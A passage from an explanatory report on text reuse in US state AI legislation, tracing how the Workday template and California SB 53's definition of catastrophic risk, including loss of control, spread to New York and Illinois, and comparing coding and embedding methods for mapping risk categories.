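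The grid therefore shows what the drafters left out, which a single similarity score would hide. The same kind of gap would appear if a legislature copied a frontier AI bill but dropped its provisions on loss of control. A gap does not show why provisions were dropped. The drafters might have left out the data security title because it was politically awkward, or because the sponsor wanted to cover the subject in another bill.

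The ACLU had endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, as its report discloses, and one of its lawyers had publicly criticised Workday's template. The counting rule leaves little room for such preferences to change the totals, but they matter more when the researchers explain those totals. For example, the researchers suggest that media coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches from five in 2024 to one in early 2025.

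That is plausible but untested. The short year doesn't explain the fall very well, since matches with the Lawyers' Committee template rose over the same months. Legislators may have switched to another text. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that at least 20 other states proposed bills modelled on it the following year. Sponsors who switched from Workday's draft to Colorado's law would lower the Workday count even if the criticism had no effect.

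### What the ten-sentence rule lets in and keeps out

Reporters had already looked for Workday's wording by reading the bills. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential copy of the template with bills in six states. The reporters also asked the people involved where the text came from, so their findings provide an outside check on the software's results.

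| State | Bill introduced in 2024 | Evidence besides the wording | Passes the ten-sentence rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 8 January | None reported | Yes |
| Washington | 8 January | Sponsor said he worked with Workday and other technology companies | Yes |
| Connecticut | 7 February | Sponsor said he considered Workday's ideas after it sent him the template | No |
| Rhode Island | 7 February | Workday said it did not lobby there on AI | Yes |
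| Illinois | 8 February | Workday said it did not lobby there on AI | Yes |
| California | 15 February | Sponsor's press release quoted Workday as having contributed | Yes |

Pham and colleagues found five of these six states' bills highly similar to the template. They did not find the sixth, Connecticut's SB 2, highly similar, although it has some of the best evidence of a link to Workday. Its sponsor, James Maroney, told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model bill. The Record also found that key language in his bill matched the template almost word for word.

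The failure has several possible explanations. Key language can be only a few sentences long, so the bill may never have had ten matching sentences. Maroney said he was still refining the bill when The Record published its article. Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each bill, so later amendments could have removed matching sentences. Their software also trimmed long bills, which might have cut some matches. Pham and colleagues don't say which explanation is right.

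The ten-sentence rule also identified Oklahoma's HB 3835, which The Record had not reported. Because the software applies the same test everywhere, it can find bills in states where no reporter looked. But the match doesn't show whether Workday sent its text to Oklahoma or the sponsor copied another state's bill.

In their 2026 article, Pham and colleagues write that they found the Oklahoma bill "in addition to" the six that The Record identified, which suggests that all seven met the threshold. According to their full report, Connecticut's bill did not, so the software confirmed five of the six and added one.

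A threshold of ten sentences can produce odd results for bills close to it. Suppose one bill copies nine sentences exactly, and another has ten loosely similar ones that each score 81 per cent. Only the second counts as highly similar, although a reader would probably think the first was the copy. The rule also counts all sentences equally, although some matter far more than others.

The template's most disputed line limits the law to tools that someone has designed, marketed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in an important decision, such as whom to hire. The Record found this line, with slight changes, in legislation from at least six states. Critics said that an employer could avoid the law by claiming that a person made the final choice. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person stays in charge. A legislature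 could greatly narrow its bill by copying this line alone, which would supply only one of the ten matching sentences the rule requires.

Template length also affects the rule. Pham and colleagues describe the threshold as stricter for the long Lawyers' Committee template. This is hard to follow because a longer template has more sentences that could match. Ten sentences might be half of a short model bill but a small part of a long one. Pham and colleagues also don't describe a filter for boilerplate, so some matches could come from standard drafting language.

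### What the search left out

The analysis covers only the latest version of each bill, so it would miss any copied wording that lawmakers later deleted, as the California legislature did with the audit duty in SB 53.

Pham and colleagues also trimmed the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, keeping only the first 1,000 characters and the 1,000 before and 2,000 after each search term. On average, this left 23 per cent of a bill's words. The trimming made sense for sorting bills by subject, because many long bills mention AI in only a few sections, but it is risky when searching for copied text. A copied section on penalties or data security would be lost if it had no search term nearby. A list of weapons or cyberattacks might be lost too, though bills on frontier AI probably use the search terms often enough to keep most of their text.

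The researchers also left out Puerto Rico because its more than 20 AI bills were all in Spanish and their software handled only English. They recommend that later studies work with native speakers rather than rely on machine translation.

Finally, the collection has little to do with catastrophic risk. Pham and colleagues sorted nearly all the bills into seven subject groups, none of which is about catastrophic risk. The largest groups cover synthetic content, such as deepfakes, and task forces. The low number of matches may therefore be a poor guide to copying in frontier AI bills, whose drafters come from a smaller circle and have fewer texts to choose from.

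### How often states copy one another

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It reports that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions, while repetition within a state is common. This description relies on a two-sentence overview posted by the organisers of an April 2026 conference. The overview gives no counts or similarity threshold, so "rare" could mean one bill in ten or one in a thousand.

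Eunji Emily Kim's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), also covers more than 600 state AI bills from the same years. The abstract describes four patterns: sponsors reintroduce bills in the same state in a later session, legislators file duplicates within one session, bills in different states use similar rhetoric, and a few bills reuse text from another state's earlier session. Kim concludes that similar wording often reflects legislative routine and symbolic signalling rather than direct diffusion.

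The dissertation and the conference paper are so similar that they may well use the same data, so they should count as one finding until someone shows otherwise.

Bills from the same state often share wording. A bill that doesn't pass usually expires at the end of the session, and its sponsor can file it again under a new number. Legislators in the two chambers also often introduce matching bills at the same time. A program that compares every pair of bills would find a lot of this copied text, but the matches wouldn't show that an idea had moved to another state. Linder and colleagues therefore excluded pairs from the same state, and for the same reason the nine matches with Workday's template are better described as matches in six states.

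Copying seems rarer when a study collects fewer bills. Langehennig and Roney (2026) identified 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills. Their collection may cover different years, but a study of 600 AI bills would have roughly a fifth as many. If those 600 were a random sample, a bill in it with one copy in another state would look original unless the sample also included the copy, which would happen about one time in five.

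The finding that copying is rare and MLex's count of 20 states that followed Colorado could both be correct. A bill can adopt Colorado's approach of regulating "high-risk" systems and dividing duties between the companies that develop them and those that use them, but in different words. A journalist would reasonably describe that bill as modelled on Colorado's, while a text-matching program might find little shared wording except in the definitions.

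### Why definitions travel more easily than duties

A definition usually needs less adjustment than a duty when another state copies it. The same definition of artificial intelligence can work equally well in Connecticut and Washington. A bill that creates a duty has to name the agency that will enforce it and fit the state's penalties, courts and budget. The duty also imposes a burden that somebody will probably oppose.

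Drafters also have good reasons to borrow definitions instead of writing their own. AI is especially hard to define because it changes quickly and has so many uses, according to Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026). It adds that Congress used to leave much of this work to federal agencies, but a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, weakened their authority to interpret the law. Members of Congress therefore have more reason to settle definitions in the bills they write. State legislators have reason to borrow because many have few staff and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, they broadly agree on how to define AI.

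Companies encourage the borrowing because they don't want fifty versions of the same term. Workday's lobbyist urged Maryland legislators to settle on a common model, and the sponsor of Washington's bill gave a similar reason for working with legislators elsewhere. Maroney convened a working group of legislators from several states to make their bills more alike, and a Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group. Wording could pass from one member's bill to another's without a citation.

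Definitions also tend to be copied in groups, because they depend on one another. Pham and colleagues mapped the 60 defined terms in the American Privacy Rights Act, a bill in Congress, and found that "sensitive covered data" relies heavily on the others. A drafter who borrowed that term would also have to borrow many of the terms it relies on or write replacements. Similarly, a definition of "catastrophic risk" may depend on a definition of "frontier model", which may depend on a computing threshold.

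The method may explain some of the difference between definitions and duties. If a legislator borrows the idea of an annual audit but rewrites it for another state's agencies, the wording changes and the software may miss the connection. Definitions are more likely to be copied intact, so a search for copied words will find them more easily. The conference paper's result is therefore better evidence that definitions keep their wording than that duties don't spread from bill to bill.

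Earlier methods could easily miss copied definitions. Wilkerson and colleagues kept only matches with words such as "shall" or "must". That filter was sensible for tracing legal powers, but it could drop a copied sentence that began "Catastrophic risk means". In *Text as Policy*, Linder and colleagues treated common legal definitions as boilerplate and lowered the scores of matches in widely repeated language.

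This matters for lists of AI dangers because drafters often put them in definitions, as in Biden's 2023 order and SB 53. A legislator who borrows such a definition to settle what a bill covers also copies the list, and may never have considered each of the three dangers separately.

Laws that share a list of risks can also differ in what they require. Two states could define catastrophic risk in the same words, but one could require an independent audit and the other only a published safety plan. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the third part of an apparently coordinated set of laws, but notes that no other American jurisdiction has its requirement for an outside audit.

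Pham and colleagues' ten-sentence threshold could miss a risk list copied word for word, because the whole list may fit in one or two sentences. Researchers looking for copied lists would have to search for individual sentences instead.

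## What does the copied definition in California, New York and Illinois reveal?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois contain almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. How the definition spread is partly on public record, so this case can be used to test how much of that history could be worked out by comparing the texts alone. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the amendments to New York's RAISE Act as a way to align it with California's SB 53, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Capitol News Illinois describes Illinois's SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York bills.

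The test uses five texts. The oldest is SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 that September. The amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed in 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article passed in June 2025 and replaced it with a new one.

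### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act define *critical harm*, while the three later laws (SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315) define *catastrophic risk*. Both definitions set a minimum amount of death or damage and list the ways a model might cause it. Lawyers call each item on such a list a *limb*. The three later laws have the same limbs, so they share a column.

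| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | Mass casualties | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Damage | At least $500 million, except for weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Weapons | "Creation or use" of a CBRN weapon | "Creation or use" of a CBRN weapon | "Expert-level assistance" in the "creation or release" of one |
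| Cyberattack | On critical infrastructure | Only as a crime, under the next limb | Any, if no human meaningfully oversees it |
| Other conduct by a model | Acts that would be crimes if a person committed them | Any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Loss of control | None | None | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |

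The threshold applies to every category in the SB 53 definition. A model that escapes its developer's control meets the definition only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that it will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Summaries of these thresholds are often slightly wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives California's as 50 or more people, but the law requires more than 50. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) gives New York's June threshold as more than 100, but it was 100 or more. A difference of one casualty will hardly ever matter in court, but it could matter to someone tracing a bill, because drafts can be told apart by details like "more than" and "or more". Tracing a bill therefore requires the statutory wording.

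The weapons part of the definition is narrower in SB 53 than it was in New York's June text. The June text covered any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon whose creation or use a developer's model had caused or materially enabled. SB 53 requires the model to provide expert-level assistance, which would presumably exclude a model that only repeats textbook chemistry.

SB 53 also has a shorter list of crimes. The June RAISE Act covered arson along with every other crime that requires intent, but arson isn't one of the four crimes in SB 53. If a model working without human oversight burned down an empty industrial complex worth $2 billion, a prosecutor using SB 53 would have to find another part of the definition that fits. SB 53 also names cyberattack, which the June text didn't.

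The exclusions changed as well. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already get publicly. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047* pointed out that this exclusion was very wide, because an ordinary person could get a great deal of information by asking AI models too small for the bill to cover. SB 53 excludes such harm only if the information is available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a model with broad training that can handle many tasks), so a smaller chatbot's answer no longer counts. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

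New York's June text had none of these exclusions. It held a developer responsible for harm that other people caused with a model only if, among other conditions, the harm was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Future of Privacy Forum considered this a narrower standard of liability than California's. New York dropped that standard in the rewrite.

### Scoring the weapons limb

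The weapons part of the definition is short enough to score by hand, with the earlier settings of 2 points for each matching word and a penalty of 1 for each mismatch or gap. In SB 53 it has 16 words, counting "expert-level" as one.

| Text | Words in the limb | Words matching SB 53 | Alignment score | Jaccard similarity of three-word shingles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 12 | 11 | 21 | 0.41 |
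| Amended RAISE Act | 16 | 16 | 32 | 1 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 1 |

The June text scores 21 out of a possible 24 points for a 12-word text. It gains 22 for its 11 matches and loses one because it has "use" where SB 53 has "release". The score isn't strong evidence of copying, because 12 of the points come from the six words "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon", which almost anyone writing about such weapons would use. The June text also lacks "providing expert-level assistance", the words that make SB 53's limb distinctive.

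An exact match on one part of the definition would be fairly weak evidence of copying, but the rest matches too. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk runs to about 200 words, including its exclusions. The New York and Illinois versions have the same words in the same order, apart from how they write numbers and an "or" before the last item of each list. Two drafting offices would not produce such similar text independently.

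The scores don't show where Illinois got the definition. Its limb scores 32 against both California's and New York's, and the scores are also tied for nearly all of the 200 words. Evidence of the source has to come from the places where the three texts differ.

### What the first RAISE Act shares with SB 1047

Morgan Lewis described the original RAISE Act as inspired by SB 1047, and the wording supports this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 version of SB 1047 gives a weapons clause that begins with the same 12 words as New York's and continues "in a manner that results in mass casualties". That version of the bill used the term "hazardous capability", but the final text used "critical harm", which New York also used.

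The final SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act also share the phrase "caused or materially enabled by", and both introduce the clause on crimes with "engaging in conduct that does both of the following". These phrases are better evidence of copying than the list of weapons, because a drafter could have worded either idea in many other ways. New York's drafters kept the structure but doubled the financial threshold to $1 billion and replaced "mass casualties" with a number.

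New York's June text also shared wording with SB 53 before New York adopted California's definition. Both define a model weight as a number "adjusted through training" that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Both require an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A researcher who started with the amended RAISE Act might credit all this language to California, although New York's legislature passed the shared wording three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

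One of these shared phrases is in the part of the definition that covers loss of control. The June RAISE Act did not include loss of control in its definition of harm, but it required a developer's safety protocol to describe tests of whether a model could, among other things, "evade the control of its large developer or user". The same nine words are in the July 2025 text of SB 53. By September, California's drafters had changed "large developer" to "frontier developer", and New York then adopted that version as part of the new definition.

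Either state could have used the phrase first, or both could have taken it from an older draft, since both bills had earlier versions. The California committee was certainly reading New York's bill that July, so California may have copied the phrase from New York, and New York may have copied it back six months later as a category of catastrophic risk.

### Which law Illinois copied

Scholars work out which hand-copied manuscript came from which by looking for small changes that one scribe made and later scribes repeated. The same method can help trace SB 315, because its official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains many such variants.

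| Provision | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | SB 315 | Illinois agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a safety framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic | California |
| Limits on access to reports about internal use | "All necessary precautions" | "All reasonable precautions" | "All necessary precautions" | California |
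| Encouragement to publish more than the law requires | Yes | No | Yes | California |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | New York |
| Definition of "person" | No | Yes | Yes | New York |
| Statement of who owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes | New York |

Illinois didn't simply copy New York's framework clause, because it uses "approaches" where New York has "handles". That one word is weak evidence that Illinois drew on California's law, since an editor could have made the change without seeing that law. The encouragement to publish more is stronger evidence. It is a 25-word sentence in SB 53 that New York left out. Illinois has it word for word except for the subsection reference, so it could not have come from New York's text.

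California can't have been Illinois's only source either. Illinois's 72 hours run from when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which is New York's wording. Illinois also repeats an oddity in New York's section on ownership statements. The section is about large frontier developers, but partway through, the drafters start calling the developer the "owner", a term the law doesn't define. The word seems to be left over from a statute about some other kind of business. Illinois's drafters kept it, though they fixed several other things in the section, including how often developers must renew the statement.

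A shared mistake like this is usually better evidence of copying than shared good drafting, because two offices might independently write the same sensible phrase but are unlikely to lose track of the same noun in the same place.

One sentence in the Illinois law combines wording from California and New York. All three laws require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, that other schedule is "specified by" the developer, while in New York it is "requested by" the developer and "agreed upon by" the state office. Illinois uses "specified by" from California and "agreed upon by" from New York. Its drafters also left out a comma from New York's version, which makes it unclear whether the agency has to agree to the schedule or only to the updates.

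Many other differences don't help show which state copied which. Illinois writes "50" where New York writes "fifty", but Illinois uses numerals throughout the act. New York and Illinois both put "or" before the last item in the definition, while California ends each item with a full stop. Illinois may have copied New York, or both drafting offices may just prefer semicolons and conjunctions. Before relying on a variant, a researcher has to check whether the state's drafting office would have made the same change to any bill.

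Software could easily miss some of the useful variants. New York's definition of a person includes a "business trust", a type of legal entity. Illinois has "business, trust", which makes two entities out of one and is probably a slip. Researchers would erase this difference when they remove punctuation to clean the texts. It is worth recording because a future bill in another state that contains "syndicate, business, trust" will very likely have taken that wording from Illinois.

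### Traces of text that New York had repealed

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely tracks the amended RAISE Act and SB 53 but adds a compulsory independent audit, stronger whistleblower reporting and a ban on local AI regulation. Some of the audit section's wording comes from a source other than those two laws.

Under SB 315, a developer must keep an unredacted copy of the auditor's report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". It must also publish the report "with appropriate redactions", send the redacted copy to two state authorities, and give them access on request. The June RAISE Act has the same series of duties in nearly the same words, including the unusual retention period, but applies them to the developer's safety protocol. New York's legislators repealed that text in 2026, and the new article has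 neither the retention period nor the series of duties.

Illinois's drafters therefore probably worked from an older New York text, or from one that shared its language. The most likely source is the audit duty that MultiState says was in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, if that duty applied the retention period to an auditor's report as Illinois's does. SB 1047's audit duty is another possible source, since the June RAISE Act took other wording from that bill. Comparing the three audit clauses would test both possibilities.

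Illinois's list of what an incident report must contain also suggests this, but the evidence is weaker. Like the June RAISE Act, SB 315 puts the list in the duty to report and adds that the incident must qualify "as defined in" the law. The amended RAISE Act and SB 53 have the list only in a section on how the state will collect reports. However, a drafter could have moved the list into the duty to report without following the June text.

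Other Illinois bills suggest that the text came to Illinois directly from California, not through New York. Both SB 53 and New York's amendment open with findings that give the legislature's reasons. California's findings include the phrase "but collective safety will depend in part on" the care that developers take. New York's drafters changed "but" to "and", while HB 4705, an Illinois General Assembly bill from the same two-year session, has "but". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced as SB 3312 on 3 February 2026, would have created a public computing project called ILCompute, a name similar to that of California's project, CalCompute.

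The simplest explanation for SB 315's wording is that Illinois legislators started from SB 53 and added New York's provisions later, though confirming this would require a full comparison of the drafts. But the bill would read exactly the same if a campaign group had merged SB 53 with two versions of the RAISE Act and sent the draft to the legislators.

The AI text in Illinois's SB 315 is newer than its bill number suggests. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) dates the bill to 24 January 2025, before New York's sponsor had introduced the RAISE Act, but at that point the bill amended a different law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* shows that legislators inserted the AI text later by replacing everything after the enacting clause. The Senate passed the result on 21 May 2026 after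 adopting four floor amendments. A program that dated the text by its bill number would wrongly identify Illinois as the source of the definition and conclude that California had copied it.

### What the reported history adds

When correctly dated, the texts show the same main route as the public accounts. The definition went from California to New York, and Illinois drew on both. New York's legislators introduced their replacement on 6 January 2026, three months after SB 53 became law, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState also reports that California's language replaced much of the RAISE Act while several of the act's own provisions survived. The wording shows details that these accounts leave out, such as the repealed New York text that Illinois's audit section draws on.

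The texts also show what changed in New York, which was a good deal more than a definition:

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Required | Not required |
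| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Not required | Required |
| Statement of who owns the developer | Not required | Required |

Most of these changes favour developers, but the threshold for deaths and injuries became stricter. This mixture could have come from the negotiation between the governor and legislators. The table doesn't show who wanted each change or whether anyone traded one for another. Legislators might have accepted lower penalties to keep the 72-hour deadline, or the two might have been unrelated.

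A researcher also couldn't tell from the wording who proposed using California's text. The 200 words would be the same whether the idea came from the governor, a legislator or a company that wanted one set of rules across the country. Finding out would take correspondence, lobbying records or interviews. Public endorsements are a poor substitute. An adviser to the Transparency Coalition praised SB 315 in the sponsor's announcement, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, but a group can support a bill without having written any of it.

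The reasons for copying the definition lie mostly in the politics around the bills. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation but dropped it from the One Big Beautiful Bill, which left the states free to keep regulating. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. Capitol News Illinois describes the law as part of a push for the states to build a national framework themselves. Matching definitions suit that purpose because they let a developer use one assessment of catastrophic risk in all three states. However, a legislature that only wanted to save drafting time might have copied the same words.

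Sponsors can use the same vocabulary in bills with different aims. One day after Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It uses "critical harms" and "safety and security protocol", the older terms from the June RAISE Act. But it would mainly protect developers from liability for those harms, provided they published the protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

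Because the definition was copied, the three states' agreement on the list of AI dangers is much weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be. New York's legislature did consider loss of control in 2025, when it required developers to test for it, but it listed the danger as a catastrophic risk in its own right only when it adopted California's whole definition. New York's drafters didn't copy everything California had written about the dangers, though. One of SB 53's findings warns of catastrophic risks "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". New York has the same finding without the three examples.

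## Can a risk category be traced when the words or the language differ?

California's SB 53 counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among its catastrophic risks. In the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, loss of control means roughly that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Most readers would say the two texts describe the same danger, but a program that looks for copied wording would find almost no match between them, and none at all if one of the texts were in Chinese.

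Researchers can link documents that have no phrase in common in two ways. They can *code* the documents, which means reading each one and marking the risks it covers, or they can convert passages into numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the numbers are. Either kind of link is weaker evidence of borrowing than a copied sentence.

### Writing a codebook and testing it

A *codebook* defines each category and sets rules for doubtful cases. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies a codebook of 24 risks to 684 federal documents. A document scores 1 for a risk it doesn't mention, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 for explicit measures, which usually take at least a paragraph. The document has to address the risk itself, so a bill that sets up an AI regulator, for example, doesn't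 count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how such a body might fail.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act shows why such rules matter. It required tests for loss of control but left loss of control out of its definition of critical harm. A coder would mark the category absent after reading only the definition, but present after reading the whole act. Either choice is defensible, but the codebook has to specify one so that coders treat every document the same way.

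The three-point scale also works poorly for lists of catastrophic risks. SB 53 names its weapons category in a single clause, which looks like a brief mention, but most of the act's duties depend on the definition that contains that clause. One coder might therefore give the category a 2 and another a 3.

To find out how often this happens, researchers have two people code the same documents separately and compare the results. The share of matching answers is misleading when a category is rare, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

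*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Suppose two coders check 100 invented bills for loss of control:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders agreed on 92 of the 100 bills. If each had said "yes" to a random tenth of the bills, they would have agreed on about 82, with 1 shared "yes" and 81 shared "no" answers. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.56 is moderate. The table also shows that the coders agreed on only 6 of the 14 bills that at least one of them marked "yes".

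If half the bills had covered the risk and the coders had still disagreed on eight, kappa would have been 0.84. A single average kappa for all categories can therefore hide poor agreement on the rare ones.

Many researchers now use a language model as one of the coders. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the same 24 risks to the public documents of 200 large companies. They report kappas of 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and people, but only 0.43 to 0.72 between one person and another. People probably disagree this much partly because of problems with the categories, which a better model won't fix.

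### A thousand documents and 24 risks

The largest project of this kind is a collaboration between MIT researchers and CSET, the Georgetown University centre that runs the AGORA database. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, mapped more than 950 AGORA documents to the 24 risks and to several other sets of categories. An April update, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), took the total past 1,000.

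The researchers gave six documents to five language models and six human reviewers, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to code the rest. Six documents are enough to reject a bad model but too few to measure a good one's errors, especially on rare risks. If a model wrongly marked loss of control in a third of the documents without it, it would still have about a 9 per cent chance of making no such mistake in six of those documents.

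The results changed a little as the collection grew:

| | Pilot, over 950 documents | Later results, about 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Most covered | Governance failure; security weaknesses in AI systems; lack of transparency | Security weaknesses in AI systems; governance failure; lack of robustness; loss of privacy; lack of transparency |
| Least covered | AI welfare and rights; risks from interacting AI systems; devaluation of human effort | The same three, plus concentration of power and environmental harm |

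According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the high ranking of "governance failure" is unusable because the model interpreted the term too poorly. The model also tended to mark risks as covered when a text contained governance-related language, which nearly every text in a collection of governance documents does. The initiative describes the patterns as indicative, and it was still working on a systematic validation when it published a version of the map that uses a March 2026 snapshot.

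False matches do the most damage when a category is rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 documents cover loss of control, and the model finds them all but also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 980. It would flag about 49 documents, 29 of them by mistake. In a study of how a category spread, people should read every flagged document, especially the earliest, because a single false match could date the category's first appearance a year too early.

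The 24 risks also divide the dangers differently from the three-part list of CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. One MIT category covers both weapons and cyberattacks, so a bill about nerve gas and a bill about hacking are coded the same way. Another, "dangerous capabilities", also includes cyber-offence, along with deception and self-proliferation. Coders could disagree about whether a clause on a model that escapes its developer belongs there or under misalignment. The heavily covered category of security weaknesses is about attacks on AI systems, so its high rank isn't evidence that legislators worry about attacks by AI systems. The MIT scores could help a researcher find relevant documents, but they can't show whether a document contains the three-part list.

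### Why the choice of documents changes the ranking

None of the three dangers has its own category near the top of the MIT ranking, partly because of the kinds of documents AGORA contains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, most are American government proposals in English, and most of those are federal. They cover AI broadly, including government purchasing and facial recognition, so the risk of a model escaping human control is irrelevant to most of them.

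This effect can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 documents are frontier AI instruments and all 20 cover loss of control, while only 2 per cent of the others do. The category would then appear in about 40 documents, or 4 per cent of the collection, and would look neglected. A researcher who had collected only the 20 instruments would report 100 per cent coverage, and both figures would be correct for their own collections.

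A collection closer to the second kind gives a very different ranking. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post from April 2026, scores 21 instruments relevant to frontier AI on 29 risks. Alignment and control has the highest average score of the eight risk groups, at 1.04, followed by governance and institutional risks at 0.85 and security and conflict at 0.73. Economic risks come last, at 0.30. The scores are one person's judgement, so small differences between them mean little, but these texts clearly do cover control.

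The two rankings agree more closely on the lowest-ranked categories. Concentration of power and the devaluation of human work rank low in the MIT results, and economic and social risks rank low in the forum post. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* attributes the gaps in company policies to self-interest, arguing that no company will write binding rules about its own market power. That can't be the whole explanation, because legislators, who wrote most of the documents in AGORA, neglect the same subjects.

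Counting mentions can also make coverage look deeper than it is, because a passing reference counts as much as a chapter of rules. Hung and colleagues separate *breadth*, the share of documents that mention a risk, from *depth*, the share of those documents that score a 3. Depth was below one half for nearly every risk.

### Reading the lists in nine frameworks

Researchers can read every document if the collection is small enough. CSIS compared six US state bills with the safety chapter of the EU Code, the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. It describes the risk lists as layers. All six bills share the core, which covers CBRN weapons and serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits with little human control. Four bills add loss of control: California's SB 53, Massachusetts's S. 2630, Illinois's SB 315 and the final RAISE Act.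 The EU Code then adds societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

The layers are a convenient summary, but they depend on counting some loose matches. The original RAISE Act covered cyberattacks only as one of many possible crimes, so it belongs in the core only because CSIS treats crimes and cyberattacks together. Three of the four bills in the second layer also share one copied definition.

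The Code's categories don't fully match the American lists either. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Every American bill includes crimes that a model commits by itself, but the Code has no separate item for them. Violations of fundamental rights come in through a second step, in which signatories look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

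A coder therefore has to decide whether the Code "covers" rights violations. If only the compulsory list counts, the Code adds just manipulation to the usual three items. If the second step counts too, the Code covers far more than any American bill. CSIS's description is fair if the second step counts, but someone tracing the three-part list needs to count only the compulsory list, because that is the part of the Code that most resembles the California and New York texts.

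A list of harms to report also differs from a list of risks to assess. CSIS notes that a "serious incident" under the EU rules can be a death, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a major security breach, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. If a coder combined the two lists, the EU would appear to have added environmental damage to the catastrophic risks, when it had only told companies to report it.

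CSIS finds much more agreement on procedures. All nine frameworks expect developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. This makes similar lists of risks harder to interpret, because a government that adopts another's procedure needs a list of risks to use with it and may copy that too.

### Measuring how close two meanings are

The other substitute for word matching is the *sentence embedding*, the kind of list of numbers that Memon and colleagues used to compare sentences in school guidance. The usual measure of how close two lists are is *cosine similarity*. A program multiplies the first number in one list by the first in the other, does the same for every later pair, and adds up the results. It then divides the total by the lengths of the two lists:

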